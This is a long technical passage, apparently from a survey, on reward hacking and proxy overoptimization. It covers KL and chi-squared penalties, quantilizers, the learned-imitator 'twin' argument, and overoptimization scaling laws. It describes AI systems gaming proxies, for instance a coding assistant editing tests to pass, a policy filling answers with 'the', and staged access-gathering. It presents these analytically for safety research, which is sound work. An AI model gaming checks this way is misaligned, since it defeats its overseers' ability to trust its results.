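Theorems 1 and 3 show that bad policies exist. They have tiny divergence and huge proxy reward, but they are one of many families of high-scoring policies. Kwa and colleagues write that with a fixed β, the outcome depends on how training unfolds. They think it more likely that reward and divergence will both grow without limit, in which case V might grow too.

The formal results are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence at a target, as some implementations do by adjusting β during training. Suppose an AI can change the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward and how much it gains from each exploit. Once the gain from each exploit is large enough, the AI loses the least reward by giving up quality.

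For example, consider the power-law error above with a divergence limit of 1 nat, where the base policy produces exploits with rewards above a million one time in a trillion. Using all of the allowed divergence on exploits makes them 4.3% of answers and raises the average reward by about 85,000. Using a hundredth of a nat to improve quality instead would raise V by 0.14 but lower the average reward by about 800, so the policy that scores best on the proxy leaves V at roughly 0.00001. In the run where the model filled its answers with the word "the", the software adjusted β to aim for a divergence of 0.5 nats.

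However, training can only reinforce answers that it samples. A run that samples 100,000 answers has about a one-in-ten chance of drawing a one-in-a-million answer, and about a one-in-ten-million chance of drawing a one-in-a-trillion answer. A model could still reach such an answer in steps if the reward rises along the way, as it did with each additional "the". If similar answers all score normally, training will probably miss the exploit.

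Recent experiments confirm that the formula for P* doesn't determine the outcome of training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) compares two procedures. One trains in a single stage with a penalty of β/k. The other trains in k stages with a penalty of β, making the current model the new base policy after each stage. Both have the same best policy, because reweighting k times by e^(U/β) equals reweighting once by e^(kU/β). The two procedures reached similar proxy rewards, but the staged one reached a significantly higher true reward. Implementations also use a rougher penalty than the theorems do. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) points out that they estimate the divergence and clip the estimate, whereas most theory assumes the exact value.

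In practice the penalty often helps. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on an ordinary proxy reward performed much better with the penalty than without it. The penalty was unnecessary when the reward model was adjusted to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers. The 2026 paper on Wasserstein regret reports that some large training runs now succeed without any explicit KL penalty, since a model that learns to reason at length may have to move far from its starting point. It is hard to tell from this how many developers still rely on the penalty for safety, but one can no longer assume its use.

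### When the base policy is itself learned

Everything so far assumes that the base policy is safe. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) examine the usual case, in which the base policy is a model trained to predict what trusted people do.

A policy that stays close to a model trained to imitate people can still be far from the people. Suppose the people never delete a customer's files, but the model, which has seen limited data, gives deletion a probability of 1%. The people's divergence from the model is only 0.01 nats, so the model is an excellent imitation by the usual measure. A new policy that copies the model has zero divergence from it, but deletes files 1% of the time and has infinite divergence from the people. Prediction training makes the people's divergence from the model small, but safety requires the policy's divergence from the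 people to be small.

The main theorem concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealized imitator that weights every computable hypothesis about the people's behaviour by a simplicity prior. No real system can run it.

1. Choose an event that has never happened in the training data and is simple to describe.
2. For every hypothesis about how the people behave, there is a twin that predicts the same behaviour until the event and then switches to pursuing high reward.
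3. The data can't distinguish a hypothesis from its twin, because the event has never happened. The twin's program is slightly longer, so the imitator gives it somewhat less weight, but not zero.
4. Once the event happens, a policy that pursues reward only has to pay for the difference in weight.

If describing the switch takes 100 extra bits, the total divergence is at most 69 nats, however long the policy pursues reward afterwards. Over a million tokens, that averages 0.00007 nats per token. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise thinking about total divergence, because a per-token limit can look strict and still allow a complete change of behaviour.

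More training data hardly helps. The amount of data the imitator has seen affects the bound only because simple events that have not yet happened become harder to find as the data grows. The complexity of the simplest such event provably grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, as the base policy. The agent played a teacher talking with a student, whom Mixtral also played, and earned reward according to how positive a separate classifier rated the student's replies. They built the agent so that its total divergence from the base policy over a conversation of 256 tokens could not exceed a fixed budget. They had first tried an ordinary penalty per token but couldn't tune it. A weaker penalty became negligible once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, and a penalty strong enough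 to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. The β of 36,000 in the capped example illustrates much the same problem.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent, acting as teacher, learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which gives a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence from the base policy came at the start, because after a few empty turns Mixtral itself predicted more of them. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent did this less reliably. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the base model's conversations to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

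With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base policy does one time in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the model but more than 10 nats from the people the model imitates. The evidence is modest, because they trained only three agents on the larger budget and four on the smaller, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little. They also acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test the theorem's claim that high-reward behaviour is simple to describe, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward.

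They propose replacing the base policy with a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it, rather than averaging over hypotheses. If the true hypothesis is among these, the imitator never rates an action as likelier than the people it imitates would, so a limit on divergence from the imitator is at least as strict as a limit on divergence from those people. The leftover probability goes to asking a human for help. The sum over time of the cube of the probability of asking is finite, so requests become rare. No practical version is known, and they are reluctant to recommend approximating one with several models where mistakes could be catastrophic.

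They still prefer KL divergence to total variation distance, which measures the largest change in the probability of any event. Under a limit on total variation, only actions that maximize the proxy become more likely than they were under the base policy, even if the base policy is perfectly trustworthy. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out actions that have zero probability under the base policy.

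### Behaviour in training and goals outside it

A divergence penalty applies to a policy's outputs. Kwa and colleagues define it as an average over the situations the policy reaches, so during training it covers only the situations that come up in training.

Suppose one version of a coding assistant has learned to write correct code and another has learned to make tests pass. If the training tasks have sound tests that the assistant can't edit, both versions may write the same programs. They then receive equal rewards and penalties, so no value of β favours one over the other. But the second version may edit the tests when given a task that allows it. The twins in Cohen and colleagues' proof are a formal case of this, since they agree on everything seen so far and differ at the first new event.

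This also limits the bounded-value guarantee. A divergence of 0.02 nats during training keeps the average V within 0.1 of the base policy's on inputs like those in training. If 5% of the inputs after deployment are of a new kind, and the model's answers to them can be anything, the possible loss rises to about 0.15. If V is unbounded, the possible loss has no limit. The omitted-attribute theorem can apply to the learned goal as to any other proxy, with whatever resources the system has after deployment, when the penalty no longer operates.

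Developers could keep enforcing the limit after training. The architecture that Cohen and colleagues used does this by comparing the agent with the base policy at every token, so the agent can't exceed the limit on any input, even a new one. The system's safety still depends on how the base policy behaves in unfamiliar situations, where, according to their theorem, a learned base policy constrains the agent least.

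A model that stays close to its base policy on the training inputs probably stays close on most new inputs too, since the same network answers both. This expectation is reasonable, and experiments could test it, but none of these theorems implies it.

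## Limits that protect against rare disasters

Even a strict KL limit can let a rare outcome become far more common. How well a safeguard protects against disasters depends on how tightly it caps the ratio of an outcome's new probability to its probability under the base policy. If no ratio can exceed 100, a disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance under the base policy can't become more likely than one in ten million, whatever the proxy rewards and however hard the system optimizes it. Designers can impose such a cap directly or penalize large ratios so heavily that few outcomes reach them.

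### Quantilizers

A quantilizer imposes the cap directly. It starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by the proxy and samples from the top fraction q in proportion to their base probabilities. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the design in a 2016 workshop paper, summarized in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). Her motivating example is an agent told to make money on the stock market that ignores whether it causes a crash.

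Suppose a hidden cost is never negative and averages c under the base distribution. The quantilizer's average cost is then at most c/q.

1. The top fraction has a total base probability of q. Picking only from it multiplies the probability of each action there by 1/q and gives every other action a probability of zero. (If the cut falls in the middle of an action, that action keeps part of its probability.)
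2. The quantilizer's average cost is therefore 1/q times the part of c that comes from the top fraction.
3. The other actions have costs of at least zero, so the part from the top fraction is at most c.

With q = 0.1, the agent's expected harm is at most 10 times the base distribution's, and with q = 0.01 it is at most 100 times. These bounds hold even if nobody knows what the cost is.

Taylor also proved that no policy achieves a higher expected proxy score than a quantilizer while keeping expected cost within 1/q times that of the base distribution for every possible cost function. One possible cost function assigns 1 to a single action and 0 to the rest, so the guarantee requires that the policy choose each action with at most 1/q times its base probability. The policy with the highest score under that cap gives the top-ranked action as much probability as allowed, then the next, until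 the probabilities sum to 1, which is how a quantilizer assigns probability.

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from its base distribution, which would be a loose KL limit. The next table compares the ratio cap with limits on KL divergence and chi-squared divergence. Chi-squared divergence is the average of the squared ratio under the base policy, minus 1. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 just meets the first three limits.

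| Limit | Event with base probability 1% | One in a million | One in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of at most 100 | 100% | 0.01% | 0.00001% |
| Chi-squared of at most 99 | 100% | 1% | 0.03% |
| KL of at most 4.6 nats | 100% | 38% | 25% |
| Chi-squared of at most 1 | 11% | 0.1% | 0.003% |

The first three rows give matching values for an event that already happens 1% of the time, but their values for the rarest event differ by a factor of 2.5 million. So we can infer little about a policy's safety from the number of nats it has used unless we also know how it used them.

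The guarantee requires the cost to be non-negative. Suppose half of the base actions have an unmeasured benefit of 1 and the other half an unmeasured harm of 1, so the average cost c is zero. If the proxy prefers the harmful half, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 does harm of 1 every time, even though the bound c/q is zero. One repair is to define an action's cost as how much worse it leaves people than doing nothing, or zero if they are no worse off. The bound then holds, but it covers only harm relative to doing nothing, so the unmeasured benefits of people's ordinary actions can still disappear.

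### How hard to select

A smaller q raises the proxy score but loosens the bound. Ryan Carey's 2019 post *When to use quantilization* treats the true value as the proxy score minus a hidden cost and looks for the policy with the best guaranteed value. For any cap on the ratio, quantilizing gets the highest proxy score, so a quantilizer with some value of q gives the best guarantee. Imitating the base distribution (q = 1) also has a guarantee, but unlimited optimization has none.

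Suppose the proxy scores of the base actions follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the hidden cost averages 0.01.

| q | Average proxy score | Largest possible average cost | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 0.1 | 1.66 |
| 0.026 | 2.32 | 0.38 | 1.94 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10 | −6.63 |

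Keeping about one action in 38 is best, but finding this point requires knowing the average hidden cost. Without that knowledge, the true value at q = 0.001 could be anywhere from −6.63 to 3.37.

The same reasoning gives some protection against the thin spikes described earlier. Cross and colleagues conclude from their theorems that developers should limit optimization pressure, such as by using quantilizers, rather than rely only on testing before deployment. If a quantilizer draws from the distribution the developers test on, its average error is at most 1/q times the average error on that distribution. For example, suppose the earlier proxy's spike, at the worst end of a line from 0 to 1, has straight sides.

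| q | Picks that land on the spike | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 8% | 0.91 |
| 0.0001 | 77% | 0.23 |
| Maximizing | 100% | 0 |

A proxy that is catastrophic for every maximizer therefore works well for a moderate quantilizer. Designers who suspect that errors concentrate among the very highest-scoring states can also discard those states. In this example, at q = 0.01, discarding the top one in 10,000 states first would remove all the bad picks.

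### Penalizing the square of the ratio

A chi-squared penalty doesn't cap the ratio outright, but it makes large ratios expensive. If the base policy brings about an event with probability b and the chi-squared divergence is at most D, the new probability is at most

b + √(D × b × (1 − b)).

For D = 1 and a one-in-a-billion event, that is about 3 in 100,000. The event may become about 30,000 times more likely, which is a much looser limit than a quantilizer's cap, but it remains rare.

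The formula is a special case of a rule that follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: the average of any quantity can move by at most √D times its standard deviation under the base policy. A chi-squared limit therefore bounds the average of many heavy-tailed costs that a KL limit does not. For example, if a cost exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the base policy, for t of at least 1, its average is 1.5 and its standard deviation is 0.87. A KL limit of 0.01 nats allows that average to rise without bound, while a chi-squared limit of 0.01 allows it to rise by at most 0.09. If the probability is instead 1/t², the standard deviation is infinite and a chi-squared limit no longer bounds the average, though a quantilizer's average cost is still at most 2/q.

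For small changes, the choice between KL and chi-squared divergence hardly matters. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) observes that the gap between them stays well controlled if the available policies can't move far from the base policy. With the chi-squared divergence halved, as in that paper, raising an event's probability from 50% to 60% gives 0.020 for both. But raising it from one in a million to 1% gives a KL divergence of 0.08 nats and a halved chi-squared divergence of 50.

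### Proxies that correlate with the true objective

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the chi-squared divergence to show when optimizing a proxy is safe. They base their definition of a proxy on how designers choose one. For example, a traffic engineer might choose average speed because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary driving. So they require only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation, r, over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Elsewhere, the two may differ by any amount. This condition excludes the negative of the true reward, but it is much weaker than requiring a small error everywhere, which they found many realistic proxies fail to satisfy.

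By their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy, which is "worse than the start" on the scale of harm used earlier. A mediocre policy that still beats the base policy doesn't count.

Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, with each reward measured in standard deviations under the base policy:

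improvement in true reward ≥ (improvement in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × D)) / r,

where D is the chi-squared divergence from the base policy. We can derive the bound by splitting the proxy into r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward. The error has a standard deviation of 1, so its average can rise by at most √D. Whatever the error doesn't account for in the proxy's improvement must come from the true reward.

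The table shows what the bound guarantees when a policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation.

| Correlation (r) | Guaranteed change if D = 2 | Guaranteed change if D = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | +0.81 | +0.56 |
| 0.95 | +0.59 | +0.01 |
| 0.8 | +0.19 | −1.12 |
| 0.5 | −0.45 | −3.48 |

To use the bound, a designer maximizes the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √D. The penalty's weight is smaller when the correlation is higher. Laidlaw and colleagues don't claim that this always finds an improvement. In some environments the bound may be below zero for every available policy, and the designer should then keep the base policy.

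The correlation is also hard to measure when rare disasters matter. Suppose the true reward is an ordinary part with a standard deviation of 1, plus a disaster that lowers the reward by a million and happens in one case in a billion. A proxy equal to the ordinary part has a correlation of only 0.03 with the true reward, because the disaster dominates the variance. But a sample of a million cases would almost certainly contain no disaster, so the measured correlation would be exactly 1. The theorem would still be true, but the designer would apply it with the wrong correlation.

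### Visited states instead of actions

The usual penalty for language models compares the two policies' choices at each step. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare their occupancy measures, which are how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. They do this because small changes in behaviour can add up. In their simulated diabetes patient, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a lower bound on the improvement in true reward.

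Suppose the base policy raises or lowers a patient's level by one unit with equal probability at each decision, and a new policy raises it 60% of the time. The KL divergence is only 0.02 nats per decision. After 1,000 decisions, the new policy will have raised the level by about 200 units. The base policy would produce a rise at least that large in about one run in seven billion.

They tested the idea in five settings, each with a proxy that leads to reward hacking.

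- Traffic: a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The proxy is average speed and the true objective is total commuting time. Cars that optimize the proxy block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flows freely and the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.
- Pandemic: a policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits the political cost of some decisions.
- Glucose: a policy gives insulin to a simulated patient, and the proxy puts the price of insulin ahead of health.
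- Chatbot: a small reward model is the proxy, and a larger one stands in for true value.
- Tomatoes: a robot waters plants on a grid. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the plants appear to have water.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty weight tried. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | Actions, KL | Actions, chi-squared | Visits, KL | Visits, chi-squared | Trained on the true reward |
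|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Same as actions | Same as actions | Not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Penalizing visits rather than actions matters more here than the choice of divergence. For glucose, the penalties on actions did no better than the base policy, while the chi-squared penalty on visits achieved 86% of the gain from training on the true reward. The advantage of chi-squared over KL is small except for the tomatoes. For the chatbot it is 0.13, about half the standard deviation of the KL result across runs. Penalizing visits to states without regard to actions worked better still in the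 pandemic, where KL did better than chi-squared, at −10.24 against −10.68. But in traffic the chi-squared version barely beat the base policy, and the KL version varied greatly from run to run.

The best pandemic result achieved only about a fifth of the gain available from the true reward. The comparison also overstates how well every method would do for a designer with only a proxy, since Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best weight by looking at the true reward. They report that the chi-squared and visit-based penalties worked over a wider range of weights, which would matter more in practice than a higher best score. Because nobody can calculate occupancy measures exactly in such environments, the researchers train a second network to estimate the ratios, and the theorem doesn't account for that network's errors.

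For a chatbot that gives one answer, visits and actions are the same. Laidlaw and colleagues expected them to differ once developers trained language models over many turns or with tools.

### Learning from a fixed set of preferences

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses the chi-squared divergence for a narrower problem, in which a developer has a fixed set of people's choices between pairs of answers from the base policy and can't collect more. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model on these choices without a separate reward model, in a way that amounts to a KL penalty. Huang and colleagues change one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities with the ratio plus its logarithm. This amounts to using a chi-squared penalty and a KL penalty together.

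If rewards range from 0 to R and the penalty weight is β, the best policy under the combined penalty makes any answer at most about 1 + R/β times as likely as before. Under a KL penalty alone, an answer can become up to about e^(R/β) times as likely.

| Penalty weight (β), with R = 1 | Largest ratio, combined penalty | Largest ratio, KL alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 22,000 |
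| 0.05 | 21 | 485 million |

With bounded rewards, this penalty imposes a cap, much like a quantilizer. In the earlier example, where the maximum reward was a million, a KL penalty needed a β of about 36,000. Under the combined penalty with β = 1, the model gets the maximum reward at most about one time in a million, and a one-point difference between low-scoring answers still changes their relative odds by a factor of more than 1.5.

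Chi-squared is preferable because it limits the error in the learned reward. A reward learned from the base policy's answers has some average error ε on those answers. For another policy, the error can grow to about ε√(1 + D), where D is that policy's chi-squared divergence from the base policy. A penalty proportional to D grows faster than this error, so it outweighs the error for any policy far from the base policy. Huang and colleagues prove that their method does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. The number of comparisons it needs depends on how well the data cover that one policy, whereas for methods like DPO it depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent.

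They illustrate this with four possible answers. The base policy gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half the time. Two answers are so rare that the data may contain neither, and one of them is worth 1 and the other 0. The fourth is common and worthless. Suppose each rare answer has a base probability of one in 2,000 and the learned reward swaps their values. With β = 0.05, the KL-penalized policy gives the bad rare answer 96% of the time, and the policy with the combined penalty gives it 0.5% of the time. This example alone doesn't rule out the KL penalty, because a larger β avoids most of the loss. With β raised to about 0.145, the KL-penalized policy gives the safe answer 94% of the time and loses only 0.03 relative to always giving it, compared with 0.003 for the other policy at β = 0.05. Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to show that no β works well for DPO.

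In preliminary experiments, a model with a billion parameters was trained to summarize posts, and GPT-4o judged its summaries against a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | Combined penalty, wins | DPO, wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

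The first row is the standard setup for DPO, where the difference is within the noise. The new method's advantage is that it tolerates a badly chosen weight or too much training. Some of this tolerance comes from a stronger penalty at the same β, since its policies also stayed closer to the base policy in KL divergence.

The theorem's conditions limit its practical use. The error bound contains the factor e^(2R), which Huang and colleagues attribute to the standard model of how people choose between answers. Going from R = 1 to R = 5 multiplies the required number of comparisons by about nine million. Choosing the best β also requires knowing how well the data cover the policy one hopes to match, which the developer doesn't know. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) removes this requirement and proves a comparable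 bound for its own method. Huang and colleagues also prove that if people's choices don't reflect underlying scores, so that they may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no algorithm can have a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the best policy.

### The base policy sets the level of risk

All these limits allow the risk already in the base policy to be multiplied. At q = 0.01, a disaster that the base distribution produces 1% of the time can become certain, and one that it produces one time in a thousand can happen 10% of the time. MIRI stresses that a quantilizer depends strongly on its base distribution. If reducing cancer deaths by causing more deaths from another illness is very unlikely under that distribution, the quantilizer will seldom do it. The base distribution also matters for the objection that an agent with a modest target might build a maximizer to reach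 it. A quantilizer avoids this only if building maximizers is rare in the base distribution, which may not be the case if that distribution reflects what AI researchers do.

Human behaviour makes a better base than an abstract distribution over everything an agent could do. Suppose the base is random computer programs, with shorter programs more likely. A dangerous program 30 bits long then has a probability of about one in a billion, and a quantilizer with q at that level could run it every time. A learned imitation of people falls between the two. The imitator described earlier deletes files 1% of the time, although the people never do, so a quantilizer using it as a base with q = 0.01 could delete files every time.

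### Systems that make many decisions

When a system makes thousands of decisions, a limit can apply to each decision or to the whole run. For example, a run of 1,000 decisions might face two kinds of disaster. The first takes a single step, which the base policy has a one in a billion chance of taking at each decision. The second takes five particular steps, each with a base probability of 1%, so the base policy completes it one time in ten billion. The table gives the highest probability that each disaster can reach.

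| Limit | One-step disaster, limit on each decision | One-step disaster, limit on the run | Five-step disaster, limit on each decision | Five-step disaster, limit on the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of at most 100 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 100% | 0.000001% |
| Chi-squared of at most 1 | 3% | 0.1% | 0.002% | 0.001% |
| KL of at most 4.6 nats | 100% | 38% | 100% | 22% |

The quantilizer's limit on each decision gives no protection against the five-step disaster because the caps multiply. Five steps with a cap of 100 allow a ratio of ten billion. The same problem applies to other disasters that take planning, such as quietly acquiring access over many ordinary-looking steps. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. The chi-squared limit also compounds, and it does better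 here only because it is tighter. The quantity 1 + D multiplies from one decision to the next, so in the patient example, where D = 0.04 per decision, it reaches about 10¹⁷ over 1,000 decisions.

Limiting the whole run instead of each decision preserves the protection but gives up nearly all the benefit. Suppose a run has 1,000 independent decisions, each with normally distributed proxy scores with a standard deviation of 1. A quantilizer that keeps the top 1% at every decision (q = 0.01) gains 2.67 per decision, or about 2,670 in total. One that keeps the top 1% of whole runs gains only about 84, or 97% less, because the scores of decisions that aren't selected individually mostly cancel out. Taylor suggests a partial solution, a "targeted-impact" quantilizer that must have a low impact only in some restricted domain. Someone then has to choose that domain, and the omitted-attribute theorem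 is a reason to worry about whatever it leaves out.

The occupancy penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues sits between the two, since it limits how a policy spends its time on average. If the base policy spends one step in a billion in some dangerous state, a chi-squared limit of 1 allows up to 3 steps in 100,000. Over a million decisions that is about 32 steps, compared with an average of 0.001 under the base policy. This is tolerable when harm is proportional to time, as with minutes spent at bad glucose levels. When a single visit is enough to do irreparable damage, the limit has to be far stricter, because the permitted number of visits falls only with its square root. Getting from 32 expected visits down to one in a hundred would take a chi-squared limit of about one in ten million, which leaves the policy almost no room to improve on the base policy.

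Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by treating each answer as a single decision, and leave settings with many steps to future work. No one appears to have built a quantilizer for a complex system. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the design as more of a theoretical tool than something people could build.

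## Stopping in time and revising the proxy

Without a working quantilizer, people can still stop optimizing a flawed proxy before it does much harm, and replace it when it no longer tracks what they want. Stopping early gives a net gain only if the true value rises before it falls, as it did for the department that started at x = y = 3. Goldilocks' law guarantees that some weakly optimized proxy beats acting blindly, but it doesn't show where the rise ends.

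### Measuring the rise and fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton traced the curve for language models. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. They used it to choose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these choices, then optimized a language model against each proxy. Since the gold score counts as the true value in this setting, they could measure the true value at every stage.

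They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and set the gold score to zero at the start. They found that these formulas fit the gold score:

- best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

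Here α controls the early gain and β controls how strongly further optimization reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve falls more slowly and reaches zero at about 7.4 times the divergence of its peak. The next table uses made-up coefficients that put both peaks at 4 nats with a gain of 1.

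| Divergence (nats) | Gain with best-of-n | Gain with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 25 | −1.25 | 0.21 |
| 36 | −3.00 | −0.30 |

In practice, best-of-n rarely goes far past the point where the true objective starts to fall. Its divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching 4 nats takes about 147 draws and reaching 16 would take about 24 million. Reinforcement learning isn't limited this way. In the experiments it also used far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a stopping point found for one method can't be relied on for the other.

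"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose its best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or 5.9 nats, and the formula still held when tested up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to zero divergence, because its slope there is infinite. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores fell less. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A language model five times larger gained less from optimization and peaked at almost the same divergence. If that held generally, developers could find the peak on a small model and use it for a larger one, but the comparison covers only two sizes.

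At a given divergence, training with the KL penalty reached a higher proxy score but no higher gold score. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, so the penalty worked like stopping early. The paper warns that this result could be sensitive to the training settings. It is still compatible with the later experiments in which penalized runs did much better, because a run that stops near the peak gold score ends with a higher gold score than one that continues past it.

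### What later studies added

The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods like DPO, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these win rates, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting the training objective for answer length, which many people suspect is how such models go wrong, changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate, but the decline remained and may have got worse.

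Aouad and colleagues asked in 2026 how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Their bound on the number of comparisons, described earlier, is half of a joint result. In the same model, a policy with a divergence of K nats and M comparisons to learn from can gain at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where, as before, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and p is the chance that an answer is relevant to a prompt. The K part follows from the cost of moving a normal average, since a rise of g standard deviations takes at least g²/2 nats. This matches the square-root rise that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had seen. If pM is 1,000, the data can support a gain of at most 3.9σ, which takes 7.6 nats, and divergence beyond that cannot raise the ceiling. Noise in the comparisons leaves this ceiling unchanged.

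This explains the curve's flattening better than its fall. Aouad and colleagues also prove that, however large the divergence budget, some choice of comparisons and proxy lets the optimized policy keep at least a fixed fraction of roughly this gain. So in their model, optimizing too far need not undo the policy's gain.

The survey by Wang and colleagues gives the usual explanation for the fall, extremal Goodhart. Strong optimization pushes the model towards kinds of answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, so the proxy becomes less accurate.

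### Why the path turns

The true value can also rise and fall when the proxy is equally wrong everywhere. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain this with geometry in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. With these frequencies as coordinates, each policy is a point, the set of all policies is a convex region with flat sides, and each reward function gives the direction in which its expected reward rises fastest. The difference between a proxy and a true reward is then the angle between their directions.

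The earlier example with two attributes, a and b, has the same geometry. The true objective is 2a + b, the proxy is a + 2b, neither attribute can be negative, and a + b is at most 10. The angle between the two objectives is about 37 degrees. Suppose the optimizer starts at a = b = 2 and always moves in the feasible direction that raises the proxy fastest.

| Point (a, b) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
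| Start (2, 2) | 6 | 6 |
| The path meets the limit (4, 6) | 16 | 14 |
| The proxy reaches its maximum (0, 10) | 20 | 10 |

Until the path reaches the limit, it runs straight in the proxy's direction, and any true objective less than 90 degrees from that direction rises. At (4, 6) the path reaches the limit and turns to follow the edge. Its new direction is 72 degrees from the proxy's, so the proxy still rises, but more slowly. It is 108 degrees from the true objective's direction, so the true value falls.

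In a region with many sides, the path turns many times. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases from one stretch to the next. The path therefore moves further from the proxy's direction at each turn, and each turn is more likely than the last to make the true objective fall. A smaller angle between the proxy and the true objective makes a fall less likely at every turn.

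### A stopping rule with a proof

Suppose a designer doesn't know the true objective but knows that its angle to the proxy is at most θ. Under the stopping rule, the designer divides the proxy's gain per unit of distance on the next stretch by its gain per unit of distance when nothing blocks the path, and stops once this ratio drops below sin θ.

This test works because a true objective within θ of the proxy makes an angle of at most φ + θ with the next stretch, where φ is the angle between that stretch and the proxy's direction. The true objective can fall along the stretch only if φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently, if cos φ is less than sin θ. The ratio that the designer measures is cos φ. Theorem 1 shows that the test is exact, since whenever the ratio is below sin θ, some true objective that the designer can't rule out would fall.

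In the example, the ratio along the edge is 0.32 and sin θ is 0.6, so the rule stops at (4, 6). The true value there is 14, which is 4 more than at the proxy's maximum and 6 less than the best possible.

The rule stops optimization when some candidate objective would fall, whether or not the true objective would. If the true objective had been a + 2b, the proxy would have been perfect, and stopping at (4, 6) would have given people 16 instead of 20. A designer who knew that the angle was below 18 degrees could have safely continued optimizing.

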